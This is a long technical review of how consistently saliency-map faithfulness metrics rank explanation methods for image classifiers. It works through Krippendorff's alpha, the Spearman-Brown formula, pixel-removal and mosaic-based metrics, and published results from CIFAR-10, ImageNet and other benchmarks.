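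To find De, put all nine ranks in one pool, without regard to the method they belong to, and compare every possible pair. The pool contains three 1s, three 2s and three 3s, which make 36 pairs. Nine pairs match, 18 differ by one place and nine differ by two places. The squared differences add up to 18 · 1 + 9 · 4 = 54, so De = 54/36 = 1.5. Then

α = 1 − 0.444/1.5 = 0.70.

Krippendorff's own formula for ranks replaces the simple difference with one that depends on how often each rank occurs. If every image has a complete ranking of the methods with no ties, each rank occurs equally often, so the formula multiplies Do and De by the same number and alpha stays at 0.70.

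With many images and no ties, alpha is almost exactly the average Spearman correlation between two images' rankings of the saliency methods. If there are only two methods and one wins on a share p of the images, two images give the same ranking with probability p² + (1 − p)², so alpha approaches (2p − 1)² as the number of images grows.

| Share of images on which the same method wins | Alpha |
|---|---|
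| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |

Gevaert et al. and Gomez and Mouchère convert the scores to ranks before computing alpha, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. If two methods produce nearly identical maps, tiny score differences can reverse their order from one image to the next and lower alpha, even though the choice between them hardly matters.

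### How high alpha should be

According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of text-analysis software, Krippendorff recommends rejecting data with an alpha below 0.667 and says that 0.800 is enough in most cases. The guide advises a stricter limit if a wrong result could endanger someone's life. Tomsett and colleagues use a similar figure, 0.65, but note that a low alpha has no strict definition. In a worked example on ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues discarded only metrics with an alpha below 0.3.

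The usual limits for alpha are strict for a comparison of saliency methods. If a metric ranks the same one of two methods higher on 90% of the images, its alpha is 0.64, which is below Krippendorff's lower limit. A prediction of the same ranking on future images would be right nine times out of ten, although Tomsett and colleagues say that a low alpha makes the ranking on future images "largely unpredictable".

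The limits come from work in which researchers go on to analyse the coded texts. Krippendorff warns in *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti* that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure what they are analysing. A clinician who relies on the score of a single map faces a similar problem, but a developer who compares averages over thousands of images does not, because averaging removes much of the error.

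Alpha also depends on which saliency methods the evaluator includes. If we add a fourth method to the worked example and it ranks last on all three images, Do falls to 0.333 and De rises to 2.73, so alpha rises from 0.70 to 0.88. Alpha now passes the 0.800 limit, even though the rankings of B and C vary across images exactly as before. Classical test theory describes the same effect of group composition: adding one very weak student to a class makes the same exam more reliable. Tomsett and colleagues therefore report alpha both with and without their edge-detector control.

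### When the images are right to disagree

Two psychologists who assess the same patient should reach the same result, so any difference between them counts as error. A difference between a saliency method's scores on two images isn't necessarily error, because the network may use different evidence in each image, and the method may be faithful on one and misleading on the other.

Sarpong and Commey's function s = 1 − e^(−5x) illustrates this. At x = 0.01, setting x to 0 lowers the score by 0.0488, and gradient times input gives 0.0476. At x = 1, the score drops by 0.993, but gradient times input gives only 0.034. A rival method that always overstated the effect by 10% would be less accurate than gradient times input on the dim pixel and far more accurate on the bright one. A perfect metric would therefore reverse the ranking between these two images, and an evaluator who looked only at alpha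 would call it unreliable.

If half the images in a large dataset were like the dim pixel and half like the bright one, alpha for this perfect metric would be about 0, the same as for a metric that returned random numbers.

Some evidence suggests that score differences between images are more than noise. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the class in the picture. Frogs, for example, generally got better MoRF scores than other classes. Fresz and colleagues found no clear correlation between the scores of different saliency methods. They suggest that how well a method performs depends on the particular image, and not only because some images are harder to explain than others. Neither finding is conclusive, because a bias in the metric could also vary with the image. Black fill, for instance, changes a black cat less than a white one. Repeating the measurement wouldn't help,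 because the same bias would recur each time.

Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that their analogy is imperfect. One difficulty is that classical reliability compares differences between people with measurement error, but they test a single network, which amounts to one "person". In practice, alpha compares the saliency methods. A skating competition may be a closer parallel, with the methods as skaters, the images as judges and the metric as the scoring rules, except that each skater gives a separate performance for each judge. If the methods compare differently from image to image, the metric may be poor, the methods may be equally good, or the quality of their maps may really vary between images.

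### Why an average can be reliable when single images are not

A test with many questions is usually more reliable than any one of its questions, because the errors partly cancel. Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for this in 1910. If r is the correlation between two single measurements, the reliability of the average of k measurements is

rk = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

For saliency metrics, r is the average correlation between the rankings from two images, and alpha closely approximates it. The table shows the result for an alpha of 0.1. These are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

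| Number of images averaged | Reliability of the average ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 36 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

A reliability of 0.92 means that if two evaluators each averaged the ranks over their own 100 images, we would expect their results to correlate at about 0.92. The ranking for any single new image would still be as inconsistent as before. Even for an alpha of 0.04, the lowest that Tomsett and colleagues measured, the formula gives a reliability above 0.99 for their 10,000 test images.

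Their results are consistent with this. Individual AOPC scores varied widely, but the confidence intervals around the averages were so narrow that they were barely visible in the plots. They still conclude that average scores don't reliably indicate how faithful different methods will be on future images. That conclusion is right for someone who has to trust one particular map, but too pessimistic for someone who wants to know which method will score better on average over a large new sample.

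Gomez and Mouchère count each image as a vote for the saliency method that ranks first on it, then calculate the smallest number of images that would give the same winner at least 95% of the time. They started with 100 to 200 images per dataset. For ordinarily trained networks, they needed on average 26% of those images to compare four gradient-based methods and 70% to compare four methods that alter the image. The calculation treats the vote shares in the full set as the true ones, so it can't show whether the full set picked the right winner. Voting can pick a consistent winner even when alpha is low. For example, if one of two methods wins on 60% of images, alpha is only 0.04, but a majority vote over 101 images picks that method about 98% of the time.

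Gevaert and colleagues conclude that when alpha is low, an evaluator needs to run statistical tests over a whole dataset before claiming that one method is better, and that when alpha is high, fewer images are enough.

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that all the images reflect the same underlying order of the methods, with independent errors of equal size. Real differences between images break the first assumption, but if the images are a random sample from a population, the formula can still describe the average order over that population, with the real differences counted as part of the error. The formula applies to average ranks, while average scores can behave differently because a few images with very large differences may determine the result.

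Independence is harder to ensure. If most of the images show frogs, their errors may have a common cause, and adding more frogs will help less than the formula predicts. We also can't learn much about one dataset from a sample of photographs from another. Fresz and colleagues compared the average performance of saliency methods across datasets and found that the ranking mostly changed. And if a metric scores blurry maps too high on every image, the formula counts that bias as part of the true score, so averaging over more images makes the ranking more stable without correcting it.

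## How reliable are the pixel-removal metrics?

Tomsett and colleagues averaged scores over the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, and the saliency method with the best average still changed with the fill value and the order of removal. Averaging over many images removes random error, so random error alone doesn't explain these changes.

They used one convolutional network, which was trained on 45,000 images and classified 86% of the test images correctly. The four saliency methods were sensitivity (the size of the gradient), gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks. The controls were the Sobel edge detector and 100 random orders of removal. They scored the maps with single-pixel correlation and with AOPC in both orders, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels and replacing them with either the dataset mean or random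 colors.

### The average winner changes with the fill value and the order

Under MoRF, gradient times input had the best average AOPC with mean fill, but SHAP had the best with random colors. Sensitivity and deep Taylor decomposition were indistinguishable with mean fill, but sensitivity did better with random colors. Under LeRF, both fill values gave the same ranking, the reverse of the one under MoRF. Deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector ranked highest, ahead of SHAP, and gradient times input ranked last.

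Tomsett and colleagues trace part of this reversal to areas of uniform color. Deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector assign low relevance to these areas, and replacing them with the mean color removes little information that the network uses. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean color also fails to erase the edge, because only the contrast changes. Both kinds of map scored better under MoRF with random colors, which break up edges more thoroughly.

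Negative relevance also contributed. LeRF first removes the pixels that SHAP and gradient times input mark as evidence against the class, and both methods scored worse than a random order under LeRF. Removing evidence against a class should raise its score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images, so the probability had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods beat the random order. Logits have no upper limit, so part of the reversal may come from measuring probabilities.

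Vandersmissen and Oramas found a similar conflict between insertion and deletion on a ResNet-50. RISE and Grad-CAM had the two best average insertion scores (0.499 and 0.492) and the two worst deletion scores (0.132 and 0.165). Integrated gradients did best on deletion and second worst on insertion. Across all six methods, the rank correlation between insertion and deletion works out to −0.66. More images would not resolve the conflict, since each average already covers 5,000.

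### How consistent the rankings are from image to image

The table shows some of the values of Krippendorff's alpha that Tomsett and colleagues obtained, with and without the edge detector among the methods.

| Metric | Mean fill, with edge detector | Mean fill, without | Random colors, with edge detector | Random colors, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
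| AOPC, MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The highest value, 0.48, is well below the guideline of 0.65. The 99.9% confidence intervals extend only about 0.02 either way, so a shortage of images can't explain the low values. With only two methods to compare, an alpha of 0.37 would mean that the same method ranked higher on about 80% of the images.

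Single-pixel correlation may be more reliable than these results suggest. A correlation estimated from 100 pixels has a sampling error of roughly 0.1, and every method's average score was close to zero, so sampling error could easily change how the methods rank on a single image. Some of that error cancels because every method was scored on the same pixels. Measuring all 1,024 pixels would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the metric itself.

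### What an edge detector does to alpha

Adding a method that always ranks last raises alpha, and the effect can be large. Imagine a metric that ranks four real methods in a random order on every image but always puts the edge detector last. Its alpha is close to the average Spearman correlation between two images' rankings,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. For two random orders of four methods, Σd² is 10 on average, so ρ averages 1 − 60/60 = 0. Adding the edge detector leaves Σd² at 10, because its rank never changes, but the denominator grows from 60 to 120 and the average becomes 0.5. This metric is useless for choosing among the four methods, yet its alpha is higher than any in the table.

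By the same arithmetic, if the edge detector had ranked last on every image, adding it to the four methods would have changed alpha from α to (1 + α)/2. Alpha would then have risen from 0.37 to 0.69 for MoRF with 100 pixels and mean fill, and from 0.04 to 0.52 for single-pixel correlation. The measured values were only 0.48 and 0.18. The edge detector had the lowest average single-pixel correlation, but it must have scored higher than at least one real method on many individual images.

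Under LeRF, the control, an edge detector, barely affected alpha. If the edge detector had ranked first on every image, alpha would have risen just as much as if it had always ranked last. The metric would then have looked more reliable even though it consistently ranked a map that can't explain the network above the real methods. The values without the control are the relevant ones for choosing among real methods.

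### More metrics and larger images

Gevaert and colleagues repeated the analysis with 14 saliency methods and many more metrics, including insertion, IROF, Sensitivity-n and infidelity. They used 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. Two of the datasets (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) contain small grayscale images, three contain 32 by 32 color images, and three, including ImageNet, contain larger photographs.

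Alpha was generally low again. Most metrics were most consistent on the two grayscale datasets, but alpha didn't differ clearly between the small color images and the large photographs, so image size alone doesn't determine it. Insertion had a low alpha on almost every dataset, and no group of metrics was best on all of them. Changing the fill value usually made little difference to alpha, whereas in the CIFAR-10 experiment random colors had cut it from 0.37 to 0.13 for MoRF. The absolute values of alpha in the two papers aren't comparable, because the papers ranked different sets of methods.

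The segment-based version of Sensitivity-n had a higher alpha than the original on the large photographs. A photograph has far fewer segments than pixels, so 100 random sets of segments cover the possible combinations better. Random sets of scattered pixels also tend to resemble each other, which probably leaves little variation in the score for the relevance values to predict.

The segment-based version's better signal-to-noise ratio is weaker evidence that this version helps compare methods. Gevaert and colleagues define the ratio for each image as the squared mean of repeated scores divided by their variance, so a metric that scored every map 0.9 would have an infinite ratio even though it couldn't distinguish between methods. Neither result shows that the new version compares methods correctly. Like their version of IROF, it also ignores the sign of the relevance.

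### Whether two metrics favor the same maps

Alpha is used to compare saliency methods with each other. Someone who has a SHAP map for one photograph may instead want to know whether it is one of SHAP's better maps. Tomsett and colleagues calculated correlations between metrics for each method, which show how far two metrics agree on which of that method's maps are better. The AOPC scores are for 100 pixels, with mean fill unless otherwise noted in the table.

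| Metrics compared | Sign expected if they agree | Sensitivity | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and MoRF | + | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation and LeRF | − | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF and LeRF | − | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with mean fill and with random colors | + | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

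For SHAP, single-pixel correlation and MoRF were unrelated, so a map's score on one didn't help predict its score on the other.

The signs of these correlations are easy to misread because a low AOPC is good under LeRF. Tomsett and colleagues describe single-pixel correlation and LeRF as slightly anti-correlated and treat this as evidence of inconsistency. If the scores are raw AOPC values, however, the negative correlations mean weak agreement, and the positive correlations between MoRF and LeRF mean that images with good scores on one tend to have bad scores on the other.

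This reading would be wrong if Tomsett and colleagues had reversed the LeRF scores before correlating them, but they describe no such step. Their results for individual classes also suggest they did not reverse the scores. Saliency maps for frog images did well under MoRF but had worse LeRF scores than maps for other classes, so AOPC was high for frogs in both removal orders.

A likely cause is that the network loses confidence in some images no matter which pixels the evaluator removes. Suppose one photograph has an AOPC of 0.2 under MoRF and 0.1 under LeRF, and a more fragile one has 0.6 and 0.5. The fragile photograph's map scores better under MoRF but worse under LeRF. Blücher and colleagues propose subtracting one order's score from the other, which removes this shared effect. The difference is 0.1 for both photographs, so the maps may be equally good.

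Fragility doesn't explain why the correlation between MoRF and LeRF was 0.77 for SHAP and only 0.11 for the edge detector. The two methods with the highest correlations, SHAP and gradient times input, are also the two that produce negative relevance. For these methods, MoRF starts with strongly positive pixels and LeRF with strongly negative ones. If those pixels lie close together, both orders damage the same parts of the image. This explanation is untested, but comparing the regions that the two orders remove could check it.

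Different saliency methods' scores also rose and fell together across images. The average correlation between methods ranged from 0.13 for the single-pixel correlation metric to 0.67 for MoRF, both without the edge detector. A high MoRF score for one map may therefore depend as much on the image as on the map.

Gevaert and colleagues also found low correlations between most metrics. The exceptions included the MoRF and LeRF versions of the same metric, which were strongly negatively correlated. They conclude that the two orders give largely redundant information and that an evaluator can save computation by using only one.

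That advice depends on what the negative correlation means. Gevaert and colleagues score both orders by the average logit that remains, so low is good for MoRF and high is good for LeRF. With these scores, a negative correlation would mean that the two orders agree. But an image that starts with a high logit tends to keep a high one in either order, which pushes the correlation upward. Strong negative values are easier to explain if the scores were first flipped where needed so that higher was always better, as Vandersmissen and Oramas explicitly do before correlating metrics. In that case, the two orders give conflicting results, as they do on CIFAR-10, and dropping one would hide this.

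Versions of one metric with different fill values agreed much better. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found correlations from 0.54, for insertion with constant and random fill, to 0.92, for IROF with constant fill and blur. They recommend choosing one suitable fill value instead of measuring with several. This is reasonable for comparing the maps of a single method, but the correlations don't justify it for comparing methods. If random colors raised SHAP's score by the same amount on every image, the correlation between the two versions would be 1 for SHAP, but SHAP could still overtake gradient times input. The winner changed in this way on CIFAR-10, where the two versions of MoRF had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77.

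### Other datasets and networks

Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one model on one task. They present their results as an example of how saliency metrics can be unreliable, not as a general finding, and advise people to run the same checks on their own model and data.

In a comparison by Gevaert and colleagues, which of two related methods scored better depended on the dataset. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several reference images, which takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. That advantage is useful for choosing a default method, but DeepLIFT still had the better-scoring map for the other 20% to 40%. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT scored better on most images.

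In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well average rankings carry over from one setting to another. They ranked eight saliency methods by how much a network's accuracy fell as pixels were removed. For the main comparison, they used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19) on each of three datasets, and counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong.

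| What changed between the two rankings | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal (MoRF or LeRF) | 0 of 9 |

The limit of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If one method moves up four places and the four it passes each drop one, the correlation falls to 0.76. Some changes were larger, however. LRP came last under MoRF with Inception-v4 on ImageNet but did much better with the other two networks.

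For a ResNet-18 trained on aerial photographs, the ranking after 200 rounds of training differed only slightly from the rankings after 100 and 150. If the rankings were mostly noise, they should have changed during training too, so the disagreement between networks probably has systematic causes, either in how well the methods explain each network or in how each network reacts to removed pixels.

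Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD and found no strong correlation between any pair of rankings in four test cases, drawn from two combinations of network and dataset. This doesn't contradict ROAD's original evaluation, which found correlations of about 0.6 between MoRF and LeRF, because Duan and colleagues would call those moderate at best.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger benchmark, LATEC, which applies 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics to ImageNet images, retina scans and aerial photographs. It uses two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the smaller EfficientNet, and a vision transformer, DeiT. For each metric, the methods were ranked by their median score over 50 images, averaged across all combinations of network and dataset. The table gives some of the ranks, where 1 is best and 17 is worst.

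| Saliency method | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Insertion | Deletion | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 16 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| LIME | 17 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| LRP attention | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 1 |

Pixel flipping and region perturbation both remove the most relevant pixels first (MoRF). In this benchmark, pixel flipping removed 224 pixels at a time, regardless of position, and filled them with black, while region perturbation removed square patches and filled them with random values. Occlusion ranked third on one of these metrics and sixteenth on the other. LRP attention, which combines a transformer's attention weights with relevance from LRP, ranked first on three metrics and sixteenth on IROF. It works only on transformers, so its ranks may partly reflect the network it was tested on.

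Klein and colleagues measured agreement among the metrics by testing whether a method's ranks varied less than random ranks would. The ranks passed this test in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), but in a large majority for three other methods, including DeepSHAP. These shares also cover metrics of stability and of how concentrated a map is, and the concentration metrics almost always agreed with each other. On the faithfulness metrics alone, occlusion's ranks never passed. With only 11 faithfulness metrics, the test can miss moderate agreement, so failing it doesn't prove that the ranks are random.

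The correlations between metrics in LATEC are easier to interpret than those on CIFAR-10 because Klein and colleagues converted the scores to ranks, where 1 is always the best. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion were positively correlated with each other, but ROAD was negatively correlated with them. These correlations measure whether metrics agree on which methods do well, while those of Tomsett and colleagues measure whether metrics agree on which images a given method explains well. Two metrics could agree on one of these questions and disagree on the other.

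Klein and colleagues report that rankings generally carry over well between datasets and networks, which seems to conflict with the results of Duan and colleagues. Much of the difference may arise because Klein and colleagues compared ranks averaged over many metrics, which smooths out the peculiarities of each metric, whereas Duan and colleagues compared rankings from one metric at a time. Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LATEC, also includes LIME and Kernel SHAP, which most of the faithfulness metrics rank near the bottom. Including methods that are easy to separate from the rest raises the agreement between rankings, as including an edge detector does.

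Even LATEC had exceptions. Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines taken from the training data, ranked first for faithfulness on both the convolutional networks and the transformer. Grad-CAM++ ranked fourth of 14 methods on the convolutional networks but fourteenth of 17 on the transformer, so its convolutional ranking could badly mislead someone choosing a method for a transformer. Klein and colleagues also adjusted some metrics' settings when the scores barely distinguished the methods, so the default settings may separate the methods less clearly.

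Faithfulness metrics, which are based on removal, again did worse than some others in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025), which compared ten metrics on three datasets of satellite and aerial images. They were less dependable than metrics of stability or of sensitivity to randomized weights. In one example, covering part of a field with a black rectangle raised the network's score for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. Klotz and colleagues point to the unnatural black patch and to the rest of the field, which was still visible. A map that correctly marked the covered part as evidence for agricultural land would have lost credit under AOPC at that step.

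## Can saliency metrics be made more reliable?

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, alpha for the removal metrics never rose above 0.48. Two groups have since tried to make the rankings more consistent. Fresz and colleagues used a kind of metric that removes nothing from the image, while Gomez and Mouchère kept the removal metrics and trained the network to handle altered images.

### Sorting relevance on mosaics

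The Focus test counts only positive relevance. Fresz and colleagues use the same kind of mosaic but count negative relevance too. Positive relevance should fall on the two photographs of the target class, and negative relevance on the other two. They add up the absolute relevance for each of the four combinations of sign and photograph type.

| | On the target photographs | On the other photographs |
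|---|---|---|
| Positive relevance | True positive (tp) | False positive (fp) |
| Negative relevance | False negative (fn) | True negative (tn) |

Such a table, called a confusion matrix, normally compares a classifier's predictions with the right answers. Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023), in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, adapted it to saliency maps, and Fresz and colleagues extended the list of metrics that use it. For a map with tp = 30, fp = 10, fn = 5 and tn = 15, the main ones are:

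- Precision, the share of positive relevance that falls on the target photographs: tp/(tp + fp) = 30/40 = 0.75. This is the Focus score.
- Sensitivity, the share of the relevance on the target photographs that is positive: tp/(tp + fn) = 30/35 = 0.86.
- Specificity, the share of the relevance on the other photographs that is negative: tn/(tn + fp) = 15/25 = 0.60.
- Accuracy, the share of all relevance with the right sign for its place: (tp + tn)/(tp + fp + fn + tn) = 45/60 = 0.75.
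- F1, which combines precision and sensitivity: 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn) = 60/75 = 0.80.

If the map's negative relevance were swapped, so that fn = 15 and tn = 5, precision would still be 0.75, but sensitivity would fall to 0.67 and specificity to 0.33. The additional metrics can therefore reveal a fault that Focus does not detect.

Fresz and colleagues calculate metrics other than precision for only four saliency methods: integrated gradients, LRP, SHAP and B-cos. LIME, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad return only positive values in these experiments, so their false negatives and true negatives are always 0. Their sensitivity is then 1 and their specificity 0 wherever the relevance falls, so only precision is informative. B-cos is a type of network that produces its own saliency maps, so its maps explain a different model from the one the other methods explain.

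### Agreement between mosaics

The experiments used a ResNet-50 and the smaller VGG-11, both trained on ImageNet, and three sets of mosaics. The first set combines tabby cats with sports cars, which a network should easily tell apart. The second combines Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look very similar. These two sets have 100 mosaics per class, and the third has 10,000 mosaics covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives alpha for the four methods with negative relevance and, in the last column, for all eight methods.

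| Network and mosaics | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 | Precision, eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cars and cats | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50, mountain dogs | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| VGG-11, cars and cats | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
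| VGG-11, mountain dogs | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

With the ResNet-50, alpha for precision's rankings of the eight methods was 0.88 on cars and cats and 0.71 on ImageNet, both above Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. With the VGG-11, alpha was below 0.6 on every set. Part of that gap may arise because a saliency map has little evidence to locate when the network barely recognizes the target class. The target class was among the VGG-11's five most likely classes for only 59% of the ImageNet mosaics, compared with 87% for the ResNet-50.

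The alpha of 0.71 may not mean the metric is more reliable than the removal metrics, because the two experiments compared different saliency methods, and some of the methods on the mosaics are easy to tell apart. In the original Focus experiments, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored near chance, and Grad-CAM++ scored well below LRP and Grad-CAM. Suppose a metric always ranked five of the eight methods above the other three, but ordered the methods within each group at random. The squared rank differences between two images would add up to 24 on average, compared with 84 for random rankings, so alpha would be 1 − 24/84 = 0.71. A metric with this alpha may therefore be useless for choosing among strong methods, even if it identifies weak ones well.

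The averages suggest that the strong methods are hard to separate. LIME had the highest mean precision on the ResNet-50, closely followed by B-cos, LRP and SHAP. On the VGG-11, Grad-CAM came first and LIME fifth.

One result supports the validity of precision. Fresz and colleagues predicted that it would be high for cars and cats and close to chance for the two breeds of mountain dog, because the breeds share most of their features. Precision was much lower for the dogs than for cars and cats, with ImageNet in between. This shows that precision depends on how well the maps separate the classes, although a faithful map can't separate classes that the network confuses.

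### A consistent ranking by sign

The highest alphas in the table are for the mountain dogs, at 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.96 for specificity, although the alpha for precision was only 0.24. The balance between positive and negative relevance can explain this. Suppose two methods spread their relevance evenly over the four photographs, so neither locates any evidence. Method A's relevance is 90% positive, and method B's is half positive and half negative.

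| | tp | fp | fn | tn | Precision | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Method B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If this happened on every mosaic, sensitivity would always rank A first, specificity would always rank B first, and both would have an alpha of 1. Precision and accuracy couldn't separate the methods, so small random differences would decide their order. The alphas for the mountain dogs follow this pattern on both networks, with sensitivity and specificity highest, precision and accuracy lowest, and F1 in between.

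The maps also fit this explanation. B-cos produced almost no negative relevance, which gave it high precision and a specificity close to 0, whereas integrated gradients balanced positive and negative relevance well and scored about 0.5 on most metrics. Fresz and colleagues noticed this imbalance and found it strongest when the classes were hard to distinguish. Still, they count the additional metrics' higher alpha as a benefit. For sensitivity and specificity, much of that agreement may only reflect how much negative relevance each method produces.

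Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP for ImageNet, but a high alpha gives little help in choosing between them. If B-cos ranked first for sensitivity on every mosaic and integrated gradients ranked last, alpha would be 0.90 even if the order of LRP and SHAP were random. The measured alpha for the ResNet-50 was 0.85. Calculating alpha for only LRP and SHAP would show whether the metric consistently ranks one above the other.

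The metrics usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on every metric. The best average specificity on ImageNet with the ResNet-50 was below 0.6. Alpha doesn't show such conflicts because it is calculated for one metric at a time. Fresz and colleagues advise using several metrics and paying attention to specificity if the correct placement of negative relevance matters.

### Which mosaics are hard to explain

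Inter-method reliability was much lower. For cars and cats on the ResNet-50, the correlations between methods' precision scores were mostly close to 0, some were negative, and the highest was 0.54, so a mosaic that was difficult for one method was not generally difficult for the others. For the mountain dogs, some correlations came close to 1, especially among Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the methods tend to succeed individually, but some fail together.

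The failure may come from the network. Suppose the network treats any large mountain dog as evidence for both breeds, and one photograph in the mosaic shows a much clearer dog than the other three. Every faithful map will highlight that photograph. All the methods then get high precision if that photograph shows the target breed and low precision otherwise, so their scores rise and fall together even though each map is correct.

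### Perfect scores from a single pixel

Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that a method could get perfect scores by assigning relevance to only one pixel. If a map has a single positive pixel, on a target photograph, fp and fn are 0, and precision, sensitivity, accuracy and F1 are all 1. Specificity is undefined at 0/0, but adding one negative pixel on another photograph makes it 1 too. Each metric divides correctly placed relevance by a total taken from the same map, so leaving evidence out does not lower a map's score.

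The same weakness can favor less extreme maps. Suppose a method's full maps have an average precision of 0.75, and the highest-rated pixel falls on a target photograph in 90% of the mosaics. Keeping only that pixel in each map raises the average precision to 0.90, although the one-pixel maps contain less information about the network.

### Training the network for the metrics

Gomez and Mouchère suspected that removal metrics rank methods inconsistently because the network behaves erratically on altered images. So they trained ResNet-50 networks with three changes, separately and in every combination, and compared them with normally trained ones.

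The first change adds masked images to the training data. For each image, the program picks one of four metrics at random and imitates its masking: it darkens the less relevant parts, darkens the more relevant parts, blacks out the top-ranked patches, or blurs everything except those patches. It estimates relevance with a rough map, made by averaging the channels of the network's last convolutional layer.

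The second change adds adversarial images to the training data. These are images altered slightly, by at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel, to push the network toward a wrong answer. Training on them should make the network's output change more smoothly as the evaluator alters an image.

The third change replaces the usual training loss, −log p, with focal loss:

−(1 − p)^γ · log p,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With γ = 2, for example, the new factor multiplies the loss by 0.25 when p is 0.5 and by only 0.01 when p is 0.9. Training therefore does less to push already confident predictions toward certainty. (The version that Gomez and Mouchère used adjusts γ to the confidence on each image.) The purpose is to improve calibration, which means that a network's confidence should match how often it is right. A well-calibrated network should lose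 confidence as an evaluator removes the evidence.

They tested the networks on photographs of birds, cars and aircraft, endoscopic images used to study Crohn's disease, and microscope images of human embryos. The 12 saliency methods were four from the Grad-CAM family, four gradient-based methods, and four that alter the image, including occlusion and RISE. The eight metrics were deletion, insertion, Average Drop, a reversed Average Drop that keeps the least relevant parts, and four correlations between a patch's relevance and the change in the network's score when that patch is masked or revealed. The table shows how much alpha changed relative to ordinary training, averaged over the datasets and metrics.

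| Change in training | All 12 methods | Grad-CAM family | Gradient-based | Altering the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.00 | +0.09 |
| Adversarial images | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Focal loss | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Masked images and focal loss | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.00 | +0.11 |
| Adversarial images and focal loss | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
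| Masked and adversarial images | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| All three | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

The average gains are modest, but individual metrics changed much more. With masked images and focal loss, alpha for the reversed Average Drop on the car photographs rose from 0.07 to 0.36. Alpha for the ordinary Average Drop fell from 0.61 to 0.50, and one of the correlation metrics fell from 0.53 to 0.42. The fall for Average Drop may not be a loss. Maps that darken little of the image score better on this metric, so its high alpha may have come mainly from consistently ranking broad maps above narrow ones.

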